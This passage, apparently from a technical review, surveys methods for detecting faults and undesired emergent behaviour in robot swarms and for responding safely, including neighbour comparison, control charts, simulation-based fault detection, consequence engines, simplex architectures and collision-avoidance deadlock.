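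Someone has to supply labelled faults to train the classifier, so the results give little evidence of how well it detects faults missing from the training data. A designer could use the trained classifier for known faults and comparison between neighbours for the rest.

### Separating a fault from a change in the surroundings

A robot that collects less than it used to may be faulty, or there may be less to collect. The collective self-detection scheme (CoDe) distinguishes these cases by comparing each robot's performance with that of others working in the same conditions (Lau, 2011).

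In the approach Tarapore and colleagues describe, each robot records its own performance and sends the figure to nearby robots. It then uses a statistical test to check whether its figure is an outlier among those it has recently received. Suppose the number of objects a robot collects in five minutes falls from ten to four. If the robots it meets have collected nine, ten and eleven, it probably has a fault. If they have collected three, four and five, the supply of objects has probably run low.

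In simulated foraging, the scheme detected faulty robots even when objects were unevenly spread or their number changed over time. However, the only faults tested were in the wheels. The scheme also needs a performance measure that robots can update often. Foraging robots can count objects, but a robot guarding an empty corridor may have no such measure.

A third explanation for a general fall in collections is that the robots are getting in each other's way. Congestion lowers every robot's figure, just as a shortage does, so CoDe would find no outlier in either case, although congestion is an undesired emergent behaviour and a shortage is not.

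### Learning what a robot should do next

Researchers at the University of Stuttgart compare a robot's motion with what a normal robot would do in the same situation. In their main example, a swarm spreads out to watch an area. An intruder in the swarm moves to take a particular spot for itself, and the other robots move away to stay evenly spaced. The intruder can exploit the swarm in this way without ever stopping or driving erratically.

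Wenger, Ebel and Eberhard (2023), in *Detecting Anomalous Behaviour in Robot Swarms*, describe good coverage by a cost that the swarm tries to keep low:

H = Σ ∫ ‖q − xᵢ‖² φ(q) dq

Here xᵢ is the position of robot i, and the integral covers every point q that is closer to robot i than to any other robot. The function φ(q) sets how important each point is. A normal robot treats all points as equally important, while the intruder gives extra weight to its chosen spot. Wenger and colleagues propose inferring a robot's objective from its movements, so that the other robots could also work out where it is trying to go. Their paper describes the approach but reports no test results.

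University of Stuttgart's *Antagonistic Behavior in Networks of Systems* demonstrates a detector on real robots. A neural network takes the robots' positions and the shape of the area, and learns how probable each movement is for a normal robot. The detector flags a robot that makes one very improbable movement or many slightly improbable ones. The swarm then excludes that robot, and the others spread out to cover the whole area. The demonstration shows that the detector can work on hardware, but not how often it would wrongly flag a robot that was only avoiding an obstacle.

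Because the reference is a learned model, this detector could in principle flag every robot at once. It would probably still miss two healthy robots stuck at a doorway, because each has stopped for the robot in front of it, as a normal robot would.

### When the whole swarm goes wrong together

Suppose ten robots are driving around a warehouse and some of them stop. Every robot can observe the other nine, and all the stopped robots show one pattern while all the moving robots show another. If the robots apply the short rule from *To err is robotic* and take a majority vote, they reach these verdicts:

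| Robots stopped | Robots flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 | The stopped robot |
| 2 to 8 | None |
| 9 | The only robot still moving |
| 10 | None |

The rule fails as soon as a second robot stops, because the healthy robots then observe the same pattern twice and tolerate it. If nine robots stop, it flags the only one still working. Tarapore and colleagues made a whole swarm stop in simulation, and the robots tolerated one another as well as they did during normal behaviour. The researchers intended this, since a swarm may have a good reason to stop, but the robots would also tolerate one another if they had all jammed.

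A stricter rule could flag any pattern shown by fewer than half of a robot's neighbours. It would detect two to four stopped robots, but it would also flag healthy robots doing unusual jobs. In the 2017 foraging simulations, for example, robots spent only 6 per cent of their time signalling the location of resources and 2 per cent collecting them. No rule that compares robots with their neighbours could detect a problem that affected all ten robots equally.

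*SyncSBC* has the same limitation, since its robots look for disagreement with the majority. Voting cannot remove this limitation, because it combines judgements that all rely on the same faulty reference.

Slow deterioration is especially hard to detect this way. *Anticipating Degradation* points out that if all robots wear out, each one is always somewhere between new and broken, with no natural boundary between healthy and faulty. Suppose the ten robots each travel 3 metres a minute and lose 2 per cent of their speed every day. After 20 days they have all slowed to about 2 metres a minute, but no robot is slower than the rest. Someone has to set a minimum acceptable speed. If it is too low, the robots deteriorate badly before anyone acts, and if it is too high, the swarm wastes time on trivial losses.

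### Comparing the swarm with its own past

A monitor can detect a shared change by comparing the swarm with a record of its normal operation. KAUST's *One bad apple can spoil a robot swarm* (2018) describes a detector that does this with control charts, which factories use to detect shifts in a production process. Researchers at the Saudi university recorded the robots' relative positions during normal operation, calculated performance measures from them and watched for later deviations. They tested the detector on simulated robots with sudden faults, gradual drift, random wandering and complete stops. According to Asia Research News, it detected every type significantly better than existing methods and needed no mathematical model of the swarm.

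A simple control chart raises an alarm when a measurement is more than three standard deviations from its normal average. Suppose the average speed of the ten robots is normally 3 metres a minute, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lower limit is then 2.7. The average falls below this limit almost at once if all the robots stop, but not until the sixth day if they lose 2 per cent of their speed every day.

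The result depends on keeping the old record. If the monitor replaced it every night with that day's figures, the largest daily loss would be 0.06 metres a minute, and the alarm would never go off. But a fixed record also raises an alarm whenever the swarm starts a different task. A designer could keep a separate record for each task and update it only after a person has inspected the swarm, though this gives up some of the automatic adaptation that made comparison between neighbours attractive.

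The record also has to contain the right measurements. *How Swarms Differ* (2026) examines how different sets of features affect comparisons between collective behaviours. People recognise such behaviours fairly easily, but a program needs numbers, such as the swarm's greatest radius, its local density or the average distance to the nearest neighbour. If a rotating ring of robots reversed direction, none of these three would change, so a monitor that recorded only them would miss the reversal, even if the robots were now driving against the surrounding traffic.

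### Detecting that a pattern has formed

Another approach is to detect when separate robots start to behave as a group. *A Hierarchical Framework with Spatio-Temporal Consistency Learning for Emergence Detection* (2024) treats this as change-point detection, which means finding when a stream of data begins to follow different rules. A change point can mark when a group pattern forms or disappears. Many earlier measures require every robot's state to be collected in one place, which is impractical for a swarm without a central observer.

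The paper describes DETect, by O'Toole, Nallur and Clarke, as the only feasible earlier method when no one can observe the whole system. DETect relies on feedback from the group to its members. Once a pattern forms, it constrains what each member can do, so the relationship between a member's own state and its surroundings changes. Each member watches for this change locally, exchanges observations with its neighbours, and decides with them whether a pattern has emerged.

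On an empty road, for example, a car's speed has little to do with the distance to the car in front, but in a jam the two are closely linked. Each car could detect this link with its own sensors. If many cars detected it at about the same time, they could report a jam without being given a description of one in advance. Unlike comparison between neighbours, this method works even if every car is stuck.

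The 2024 paper uses a neural network to learn the relationships. It represents the system as a network of links that changes over time, and combines information from individual members into a description of the whole. This can capture more complicated relationships than a few chosen measurements can, but it requires training and more computation.

Information theory offers a general way to measure such relationships. The mutual information between two quantities X and Y is the amount that knowing one tells an observer about the other:

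I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x,y) is how often the values x and y occur together, and p(x) and p(y) are how often each occurs. Suppose X and Y are the headings of two neighbouring robots, each north, east, south or west. If the robots turn independently, the mutual information is 0. If they always face the same way, and face each of the four directions equally often, it is 2 bits. A rise from near 0 towards 2 bits would indicate that the robots had become coordinated, even if the monitor had no description of the pattern.

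Estimating these frequencies takes a lot of data. With k possible headings and n independent observations, chance adds about (k − 1)² / (2n ln 2) bits to the estimate for two unrelated robots. For four headings, 20 observations add about 0.3 bits, which could look like real coordination, while 1,000 add less than 0.01. With 16 headings, even 1,000 observations add about 0.16 bits. At one observation a second, 1,000 take 17 minutes, but the monitor needs longer because a robot's heading usually changes little in a second, so successive observations aren't independent. Pooling data from many pairs of robots would speed this up if all the pairs behave alike.

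Some kinds of order also don't produce high mutual information. If all the robots jam while facing north, their headings never vary, so knowing one robot's heading adds no information about another's. The mutual information is then 0, as it is for robots moving independently. A monitor should therefore also check the entropy of the headings, which would fall to 0 in the jam but stay high for independent robots.

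*Detection and emergence* (2011) suggests a way to distinguish a new pattern from disorder. At first, a model predicts the system correctly. Then the system departs from the prediction. Finally, a new model describes the system more simply, using a new measurement or a new combination of old ones. For example, a model that predicts ten robots separately may start to fail, after which "they are rotating as a ring" describes all ten at once. A monitor can detect the failed prediction automatically, for instance by comparing the robots' behaviour with an onboard simulation. Finding the simpler description is harder and often requires a person.

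### Is the new behaviour harmful?

These detectors all measure how far the swarm's behaviour is from a reference, which isn't enough to show whether the behaviour is harmful. A better way of doing the task can be as far from the reference as a dangerous one. In the beacon experiments by O'Keeffe and colleagues, robots with partly failed sensors sometimes led the swarm to its goal faster, and an anomaly detector might have flagged those robots even though they were the most useful in the group.

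A delay can make a healthy robot look abnormal. In two of the 2017 flocking runs, one to five healthy robots took 40 to 120 seconds to find the flock, and the others flagged them. Tarapore and colleagues had suggested in 2013 that flagged robots should undergo tests designed for their task. Such tests would clear a healthy robot that arrived late, but they would probably also clear two robots stuck at a doorway.

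A monitor could instead check the anomaly against separate measures of harm, such as collisions, near misses, energy use and completed deliveries. If the swarm formed an unfamiliar pattern and deliveries fell, that would be a reason to intervene. If deliveries rose and nothing else got worse, the monitor could record the pattern for an engineer to examine. The designer would have to list the harms beforehand, but that is easier than listing every behaviour that might cause them. For example, Waymo could have measured noise near its lot without predicting that its cars would honk at one another.

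Recent research has focused on other parts of the problem, such as measuring how behaviours differ. *Anticipating Degradation* comes closest to judging harm because it examines when wear becomes a problem for the robot and for the swarm, but it covers deteriorating hardware, not new patterns among healthy robots.

Measures of harm can also reveal a problem too late. In the warehouse simulations by Kuckling, Luckey and colleagues, some runs sustained maximum throughput at arrival rates that made others collapse. A monitor that checked only current deliveries would have detected no problem shortly before a swarm jammed, so it would also need to estimate what the swarm would do next.

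## Can simulation predict trouble before it happens?

With predictive simulation, the monitor can estimate what a swarm will do next by running a model of it faster than real time, starting from the robots' present positions. Designers also simulate swarms before deployment, but they have to guess which situations the robots will meet.

A monitor can compare the prediction with what the robots actually do, because a large difference suggests that something is wrong now. It can also act on the prediction immediately, by rejecting an action that would end in a collision or by starting a response early.

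### Comparing a robot with its simulated copy

In *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems*, Millard (2016) proposed giving every robot a small simulator and a copy of its neighbours' control program. The robot places simulated copies of its neighbours where the real ones are, facing the same way, and runs the program for a few seconds of simulated time. Sensors and motors are noisy, so it repeats the run many times and gets a cluster of possible end points for each neighbour. After the same number of seconds in reality, it flags any neighbour that has ended up too far from its cluster. It then restarts the simulation from the latest observed positions.

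Comparing each robot with a simulated copy accounts for the robot's situation. If a robot stops because another is in its way, its copy stops too, so the monitor does not flag it. Unlike outlier detection, this method does not assume that most of the swarm is healthy.

Millard, Timmis and Winfield, in *Run-time Detection of Faults in Autonomous Mobile Robots*, tested the idea on one real e-puck. The robot drove at 2.6 centimetres a second in an empty circular arena 80 centimetres across, turning away when it came near the wall. Cameras tracked its position. To imitate a minor fault, they slowed its left wheel, which made it veer gently to the left.

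Detection depended on the prediction horizon, the time between resetting the simulation and comparing its prediction with the robot's actual position. With a horizon of 5 seconds, the faulty robot had not moved far enough from the healthy path for reliable detection. With 10 seconds, detection was almost perfect, and the best threshold for detecting a fault was 57 millimetres from the average predicted position. With 15 seconds, detection was much worse because the robot was more likely to meet the wall before the next reset, and the simulator's simplified model of the infrared sensors predicted the turn there poorly. Even at 10 seconds, the researchers had to average successive results to remove false alarms near the wall.

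### How quickly a prediction goes wrong

Even a small reality gap causes errors that build up over the prediction horizon. Suppose a robot drives at 0.2 metres a second, and its real heading differs by 5 degrees from its heading in the simulation. It drifts from its predicted path at 0.2 × sin 5° metres a second, or about 1.7 centimetres a second, so after 10 seconds it is about 17 centimetres away.

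With a limit of 57 millimetres, the monitor would flag this healthy robot after just over 3 seconds. The e-puck in the experiment moved so slowly that the same heading error would have put it only 23 millimetres off course after 10 seconds. A limit that works for a slow robot may therefore be useless for a faster one.

Raising the limit to 20 centimetres would prevent the false alarm at 10 seconds, but it could hide a real fault. The table compares the healthy robot with one whose damaged wheel makes it turn an extra degree every second.

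| Prediction horizon | Healthy robot, heading wrong by 5° | Faulty robot, turning 1° per second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 9 cm off course | 4 cm off course |
| 10 seconds | 17 cm | 17 cm |
| 20 seconds | 35 cm | 69 cm |

The fault stands out only at 20 seconds because a steady turn carries the robot away from its path at an increasing rate. A longer horizon therefore helps in open space. A faulty robot's heading error and the pull of its wheel could also partly cancel if they were in opposite directions.

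Prediction errors grow faster when robots react to one another, and robots in a swarm rarely have open space for long. Suppose robots A and B are heading for the same gap. In the simulation, A is 2 centimetres ahead and goes first, but in reality B is ahead and A waits. A few seconds later, A and any robot that had to steer round it may each be a metre from their predicted positions.

Larger swarms have more of these encounters. If the simulation predicts each encounter correctly with probability 0.9, and ten robots have ten encounters in 10 seconds, the chance that it predicts all of them correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. Twenty robots at the same density would have about 20 encounters, and the chance would fall to 12 per cent.

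Millard identified two further problems. A neighbour may react to a robot that the observer cannot detect and so has not simulated. A faulty robot can also make a healthy one look faulty. If robot D's motors have failed, the simulation wrongly predicts that D will approach A and that A will turn aside. The real A drives straight on, so the monitor flags it as faulty. Millard concluded that looking ahead was not accurate enough to detect faults in a swarm, and developed a version that looks back instead.

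### Replaying the last five seconds

In the revised method, a robot records five seconds of its neighbours' movements and then simulates the same five seconds. It runs a separate simulation for each neighbour that it observed at both the start and the end. Only the neighbour being checked runs its control program, while the other robots repeat their recorded movements, so an error in predicting one robot cannot spread to the others. The robots also share their observations, so the simulation can include robots that the neighbour detected but the observer did not.

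The observer repeats each simulation 30 times, which gives end points e₁ to e₃₀. It places a smooth bump, K, over each one and averages them to estimate how likely a healthy robot is to finish at any point x:

p(x) = (1/30) Σ K(x − eᵢ)

The limit is the lowest value of p among the 30 end points. If p at the neighbour's real end point is below that limit, the observer flags the neighbour. The region that counts as healthy can therefore have any shape, including two separate patches if a healthy robot might have gone round another robot on either side.

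Millard tested this on ten simulated robots gathering into a group, with 100 runs for each of seven faults. The detection rate is the share of checks on the faulty robot that flagged it as faulty.

| Fault in one robot | Median detection rate |
|---|---|
| Both motors fail | 99% |
| One wheel turns at half speed | 99% |
| The robot broadcasts random data about its program's state | 97% |
| The motors repeatedly cut out for 2 seconds | 95% |
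| The program jumps to a random state | 93% |
| The robot cannot detect any other robot | 80% |
| The robot cannot detect others in the 90° ahead of it | 56% |

Sensor faults were harder to detect partly because the simulation relied on the faulty robot's own observations. A robot that detects no neighbours reports none. If the observer can't detect them either, it leaves them out of the simulation, and the simulated robot behaves like the faulty one. The robot that broadcast random data moved normally, but the observer flagged it because the false data started the simulation in the wrong state. A Byzantine robot that chose its false data to match its movements would probably be harder to detect.

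The detector's median detection rate was at least 90 per cent when six of the ten robots had random faults at once, and also in swarms of up to 25 robots with a fifth of them faulty.

The false alarm rate, however, was about 25 per cent. Each robot checked an average of three neighbours every five seconds, so ten healthy robots would make about 30 checks and raise seven or eight false alarms in that time. Millard suggests taking the majority of several successive verdicts. In one example, a majority over six verdicts removed every false alarm, but collecting six verdicts takes 30 seconds.

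Real robots would probably do worse. Millard assumed that position measurements had a typical error of 1 millimetre, and found that an error of 5 millimetres caused too many false alarms for the detector to be useful. The e-puck's actual sensor for locating its neighbours has an average distance error of 2.39 centimetres. The tests also had no reality gap, because the same simulator stood in for the real swarm and generated the robots' predictions. This may explain why longer prediction periods, up to 10 seconds, reduced false alarms in these tests, while a 15-second period increased them on the real e-puck.

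A mismatch does not identify the fault. Millard proposes simulating the neighbour with each known fault in turn to see which one reproduces its movements. This would not distinguish every pair of faults. *Towards Fault Diagnosis in Robot Swarms* (O'Keeffe, Tarapore and colleagues, 2017) points out that a robot with frozen software can look the same to an observer as one with failed sensors.

### Simulating an action before taking it

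Alan Winfield's consequence engine uses simulation to help a robot choose its next action. The robot copies its surroundings, including any other robots nearby, into a simulator and simulates one of its possible actions for several seconds. It scores the outcome, resets the simulator and tries the next action. The engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary control program and signals to it which actions are safe. Winfield, Blum and Liu suggested scoring outcomes on a scale where 0 is safe, 4 might be a slow collision, and 10 is a fall into a hole.

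They tested the engine on real e-pucks, in experiments that Millard describes. Robot A had to cross an arena to a goal. Robot H, which stood in for a person, was driving towards a virtual hole that only A could detect. When A's simulation showed H falling in, A left its route and drove into H's path. H turned away to avoid a collision and missed the hole, and A went on to its goal. This worked in every run.

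The researchers then added another robot, equally far from the hole and also heading towards it. A saved at least one of the two robots in about 58 per cent of 33 runs, and both in 9 per cent. In one failed run, the engine favoured neither rescue, so A tried both and managed neither. The same symmetry stops two robots at a doorway. A rule that made A finish whichever rescue it began might have helped. The successes came partly from small differences in the robots' positions and starting times, which made one robot appear to be in danger first.

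A related experiment by Blum was closer to a swarm. One robot with a consequence engine crossed an arena in which five others were driving around avoiding obstacles. It simulated only the robots within its sensor range, and changed course if the simulation predicted that any of them would come too close. In an example run, it reached the other side safely.

Choosing an action needs less accuracy than detecting a fault. If one route ends in the hole and another passes a metre from it, an error of 17 centimetres does not change which route is safer. This is probably why looking ahead worked here, although Millard had to abandon it for fault detection in swarms. The robots' simple programs also helped. A had a copy of H's program, which kept no memory of earlier events, so H's position and heading were enough to start the simulation.

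A monitor could use the same method to compare responses for a whole swarm, such as carrying on, spacing the robots further apart or holding half of them back. These experiments tested only one robot's choices, so they are weak evidence that this would work. Robots that act on predictions can also make one another's predictions wrong. In Millard's example, robot B detects a fault in robot C and goes to help. Robot A's simulation of B does not include B's fault detector, so it does not predict the detour, and A flags B as faulty.

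### The cost of simulating many futures

The consequence engine updated its advice twice a second. Its simulator ran 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds in each half-second. That was enough to look 10 seconds ahead for about 30 actions. If the robot repeated each simulation 30 times to allow for noise, as Millard's detector does, it would have time to test only one action.

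Choosing actions for several robots together takes much more computation. Five robots with four possible actions each have 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations, and ten robots have more than a million. A monitor would have to compare a few prepared plans instead of searching all the combinations.

Millard's detector avoids this growth because it checks neighbours separately. With three neighbours, a robot runs 90 five-second simulations (30 per neighbour) every five seconds, so its simulator has to run 90 times faster than real time. With nine neighbours, it would have to run 270 times faster. The computation each robot needs stops rising once no more neighbours fit within range, however large the swarm is. Predicting B's detour to help C would take far more computation, because A would have to simulate B's 90 simulations within each of its own 90, for a total of 8,100.

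There are ways to reduce the computing load. The repeated runs are independent, so a graphics processor can carry out many of them at once. Millard also suggests using an anomaly detector that needs less computation to decide when to start the simulations, or checking a random sample of neighbours each time. Sampling would delay the detection of some faults.

Rare problems require more runs, because a single run could easily miss a jam that happens only sometimes, as in the warehouse simulations by Kuckling and colleagues. If a swarm has a 5 per cent chance of jamming in the next ten minutes, there is a 21 per cent chance that none of 30 simulated runs would jam, but only a 0.6 per cent chance that none of 100 would. However, the monitor would only have to predict how often jams occur, not which robots jam. A simulation that gets individual encounters wrong might still estimate this well,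 provided its errors do not make jams systematically more or less likely.

A central computer, rather than the robots, could run the simulations. Engineers often use the term digital twin for a simulation kept up to date with measurements from a physical system. The consequence engine experiments used a similar arrangement, in which an overhead tracking system supplied the robots' positions and a separate server ran the simulator. A digital twin of a whole swarm could include every robot, so it would not leave out any that a neighbour might react to. But it would need current data from all of them, which a swarm with short-range radios may be unable to supply. It would also have to model more interactions, since 10 robots form 45 pairs and 100 robots form 4,950.

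### Predicting wear without a simulation

Gradual wear can give measurable warnings, so the early maintenance that *Anticipating Degradation* proposes does not require simulating the swarm. In *Predictive Fault Tolerance for Autonomous Robot Swarms*, O'Keeffe and Millard (2023) modelled five robots digging a tunnel while dust gradually built up on their motors, sensors and digging tools. A clogged motor first draws more power to keep up its speed, and slows down only later. In their model, power use roughly doubled before the robot's movement noticeably changed.

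Each robot therefore monitored its own power use. For each type of activity, it kept up to 50 readings, each averaged over a tenth of a second. If the median exceeded a set threshold, the robot returned to base for maintenance before it failed. To monitor its sensors, it checked whether neighbours within 2 metres had received its signals.

The researchers ran ten 15-minute simulations with the robots wearing out at different rates. Nine robots in total ran out of power without the early warnings, and none did with them. With the warnings, the swarm dug nearly as much as one with no wear, but used almost twice as much power. When only the sensors were wearing out, the warnings slightly reduced digging, because the robots spent time returning for maintenance and this small swarm could usually manage with some worn sensors.

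The robots often failed to detect wear in their digging tools until it was well past the intended limit, because they spent little time digging and so had few relevant readings. O'Keeffe and Millard suggest regularly testing parts that robots seldom use. A designer also has to know which measurement changes first, so the approach suits known problems and would not predict a new kind of jam.

### Can a simulation reveal an unknown behaviour?

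A simulation can produce a behaviour that nobody anticipated if the model contains its cause. A simulation of Waymo's crowded lot might have shown the honking before it woke anyone, but not if it had modelled one car at a time or left out the horns.

Someone also has to define what counts as a bad outcome. A simulation of the lot that counted only collisions would have rated the honking cars as safe. A consequence engine that scored only collisions would have the same problem with two robots at a doorway. Stopping would score best for both because it avoids a collision, so the engine would help cause a deadlock. Scoring progress as well would reveal the deadlock, provided the simulation ran long enough to distinguish it from a short wait.

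Comparing the simulation's predictions with the robots' observed behaviour would miss this deadlock, however accurate the simulation, because the simulated robots would stop too. Millard's detector could in principle flag all ten robots in a warehouse if their motors failed together, but it would flag none if they were healthy and had jammed because of the rules they followed.

By contrast, if the model leaves out a slippery floor, the simulation will not predict the skids, but the real robots will soon end up away from their predicted positions. The monitor can detect this difference even though nobody has described its cause. Differences across much of the swarm are also a reason to stop acting on the simulation's forecasts, because those forecasts come from the same model.

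## What should a swarm do when it cannot identify the problem?

A swarm that detects a problem but cannot identify it has no planned response to use. It can return to an earlier version of its software, if somebody has saved one, or switch to a fallback, which is a simple behaviour that its designers have already tested.

A fallback has to be safe under many possible causes, including some that nobody has thought of. It should depend on as few sensors, motors and radio links as possible, since any of them might have failed. It also has to be safe when every robot adopts it at once. Fifty robots that stop in a corridor can block it completely, whereas one would only be an obstacle. Designers also need to plan who will collect or restart the robots afterwards.

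### Stop, slow down, spread out, return or land?

| Fallback | Ground robots | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Needs no navigation, but can block doors and exits | Hovering needs working motors, an accurate position and battery power |
| Slow down | Shortens braking distances, but can lengthen queues | Gives more time to react, but may drain the battery before the drone reaches a landing place |
| Spread out | Relieves crowding, but needs free space and can break radio links | Makes collisions less likely, but can carry drones over people |
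| Return to base | Brings robots to people who can inspect them, but can cause a jam there | Brings paths together, so drones that cannot detect each other may collide |
| Land | Does not apply | Ends the flight quickly, but there may be water, a road or a crowd below |

Slowing down is often a good first step for ground robots while the monitor gathers more evidence. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a robot at half speed needs a quarter of the distance to stop. This helps whether the cause is a software error, a slippery floor or a neighbour behaving strangely.

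The right response also depends on the problem, so it is hard to choose one without knowing what the problem is. Two robots stuck at a doorway have already stopped, so stopping them changes nothing. Spreading out would free them if there were room behind them, but it would worsen the problem in a swarm that was already losing radio contact.

In *A checklist for safe robot swarms*, Hunt and Hauert (2020) described an imaginary swarm of 100 small floating robots that monitor pollution in a harbour. An operator on the harbourside can broadcast a stop message, which the robots pass on before travelling to one area for collection. Elsewhere in the checklist, they note that the robots could damage boats or the harbour if they all gathered in one place, and they propose safeguards against dense gathering. The designer would have to reconcile these safeguards with the collection procedure, for example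 by calling the robots in a few at a time.

In this design, a robot switches itself off if it loses power or if a sensor or motor breaks. This is a reasonable fallback because the robot floats and harbour staff can easily find it. A flying drone that followed the same rule would fall. Designers can sometimes make a fallback safer by changing the robot's body instead of its program.

The broadcast may not reach robots that have lost contact with the others. Each robot could instead adopt the fallback by itself after a set time without messages. But a brief radio failure might then stop the whole swarm needlessly.

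The standard IEEE 7009-2024 sets a baseline of methods and tools for designing fail-safe mechanisms in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems (IEEE, 2024). Wallace's *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* describes it as a framework of requirements. The standard covers autonomous systems in general, so a swarm designer would still have to work out what happens when hundreds of robots use the same mechanism together.

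### Handing control to a simpler program

The simplex architecture lets engineers use a complex controller that they cannot prove safe, with a simpler one ready to take over. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two programs that sort a list. Engineers have proved that the slower program always works, but the faster one is too complicated to verify.

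The computer runs the fast program first, but lets it only rearrange the items, not add, delete or alter them. A checker then goes through the list once to confirm that it is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is always correct and usually quick. Sha points out that this would still be true if a person replaced the fast program.

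Checking a robot's command is harder than checking a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether the command is correct. Simplex instead checks whether the command could take the robot into a situation that the simple controller couldn't handle. It has three parts:

- The advanced controller does the robot's normal work. It can be as complicated as the designer likes, and may include a neural network.
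- The baseline controller is simple enough to verify, and its only job is to keep the robot safe.
- The decision module contains the switching rule, which hands control to the baseline controller while that controller can still keep the robot safe.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) calls a state recoverable if the baseline controller can keep the system safe from then on. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at its top speed of 2 metres a second and can slow down by 1 metre a second every second, so it needs 2 metres to stop. At 1.5 metres from the wall, it has not hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash. If the decision module checks the robot every half-second, the robot can travel another metre before the next check. The baseline controller should therefore take over when the robot is 3 metres from the wall.

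Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. Its second controller is based on the rules for flying the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the limits where the second controller could fly it.

For the safety argument to hold, engineers have to verify that faults in the advanced controller cannot corrupt the simple one, that the simple one always runs on time, and that it works despite the faults they have decided to allow for. The last condition matters a great deal when the problem is unidentified. For example, if the robot's brakes have worn, it may need 3 metres to stop instead of 2, and a switching rule based on 2 metres will act too late.

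The switching rule does not depend on why the robot is approaching the wall, so simplex can handle many causes that nobody anticipated. But the designer still has to specify the harm, as with predictive simulation.

It can also be difficult to prove in advance that a baseline controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. The method prevented collisions in a group of robots and in groups of F-16 aircraft, although the controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. This gives designers a wider choice of baseline controllers.

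### Simplex for a whole swarm

Traditional simplex is designed for systems with a central controller, which a swarm does not have. In the Distributed Simplex Architecture, every robot has its own advanced controller, baseline controller and decision module, all of which use only the states of that robot and its neighbours. Each robot switches between its two controllers independently, so one may be avoiding a collision while the rest carry on with the task.

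For a flock, Mehmood and colleagues measure the safety of each pair of neighbours with the function

h = √(4a(d − d_min)) − Δv

Here d is the distance between the two robots, d_min is the smallest distance allowed, Δv is the speed at which they approach each other, and a is each robot's maximum acceleration or braking. If h is zero or more, the pair can still brake in time.

In their simulated flock, a was 5 and d_min was 2. If these are in metres and seconds, two robots approaching each other at a combined speed of 3 metres a second need 3² / (4 × 5), or 0.45 metres, between them to stop, so they have to be at least 2.45 metres apart.

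However, the decision modules check only every 0.1 seconds, and in the worst case the advanced controllers might accelerate both robots towards each other between checks. Their closing speed would rise to 4 metres a second and the gap would shrink by 0.35 metres. They would then need 0.8 metres to stop, so the baseline controllers should take over by the time the robots are 2 + 0.8 + 0.35 = 3.15 metres apart.

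Mehmood and colleagues use a quicker estimate, λ, which is the fastest rate at which h could fall at that moment multiplied by the time between checks. The baseline controller takes over when h < λ. In this example, that happens at about 3.08 metres, which is slightly too late in the worst case because h falls faster as the robots get closer. A designer who needed a strict guarantee could add a small margin or check more often.

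Control returns to the advanced controller when h > mλ for every neighbour, where m is greater than 1. Without this gap between the two limits, a robot near the boundary could switch controllers at almost every check.

While the baseline controller is active, it ignores the mission and chooses the acceleration that makes the robot safer as quickly as possible. It gives most weight to the neighbours the robot is closest to colliding with. The robots do not share their plans, so each assumes that its neighbours will not accelerate and takes half the responsibility for avoiding a collision with each one.

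Mehmood and colleagues prove that if the swarm starts in a recoverable state and every robot uses the architecture, the swarm stays safe. They assume that the robots are identical, detect their neighbours' positions and speeds accurately, and run their checks at the same time, although they expect they could relax the timing assumption. The guarantee would not cover a Byzantine robot that steered at its neighbours or a robot whose motors had failed, because neither would do its half of the braking.

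The first test of the architecture used 15 simulated robots that followed ordinary flocking rules for 50 seconds. Without the architecture, robots repeatedly came within the minimum distance of each other, and the flock took about 40 seconds to settle. When the robots started from the same positions with the architecture, no pair came too close and the flock settled in about 18 seconds. The baseline controllers controlled the robots for only 2.47 per cent of the time.

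In another simulation, four robots had to pass through a series of points along paths that would otherwise have made them collide, and they kept a safe distance throughout. Mehmood and colleagues also simulated a small electricity grid whose agents were devices that feed power into it. The architecture kept the voltages within safe limits throughout the two-second simulation.

These results suggest that a safety controller can prevent collisions while intervening very little. But the flocking comparison used one starting arrangement, and the simulated robots measured their neighbours' positions and speeds without error. The team left tests on physical robots to future work. Real sensors would require larger margins, which would probably make the baseline controllers take over more often.

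### How collision avoidance can cause a deadlock

Barrier certificates prevent collisions without a separate baseline controller. Each robot calculates the command its task calls for, then changes it as little as possible to keep a safe distance from every neighbour.

Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, analyse the method for robots that can set their velocity directly. If û is the velocity that the task calls for, the robot chooses the velocity u that makes

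‖u − û‖²

as small as possible, subject to a speed limit for each neighbour:

speed towards the neighbour ≤ γ(d² − D²) / (4d)

Here d is the distance to the neighbour, D is the safety distance, and γ sets how late the robot may brake. With D = 0.5 metres and γ = 1 per second, a robot may approach a neighbour 2 metres away at up to 0.47 metres per second. At 1 metre the limit is 0.19 metres per second, and at 0.5 metres it is zero. A robot that wants to travel at 0.4 metres per second would therefore be unrestricted at first, then slow down smoothly.

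Now suppose two such robots meet head-on, and each one's goal lies directly behind the other. Each robot's desired velocity points straight ahead. As they approach, the closest permitted velocity is in the same direction but slower, and it reaches zero when they are half a metre apart. They are then deadlocked, even though they could drive round each other, because any sideways movement would be further from the desired velocity than standing still.

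Grover and colleagues prove that this always happens when two robots and their goals lie on one line in this way. Giving one robot a stronger pull towards its goal does not prevent it. They also show three real Khepera robots (small wheeled laboratory robots) stopping short of their goals until a person intervened.

So a safeguard against collision can produce another undesired emergent behaviour, deadlock. Loosening the safety limit would not prevent deadlock, because it occurs at that limit. The robots would either stop closer together or collide.

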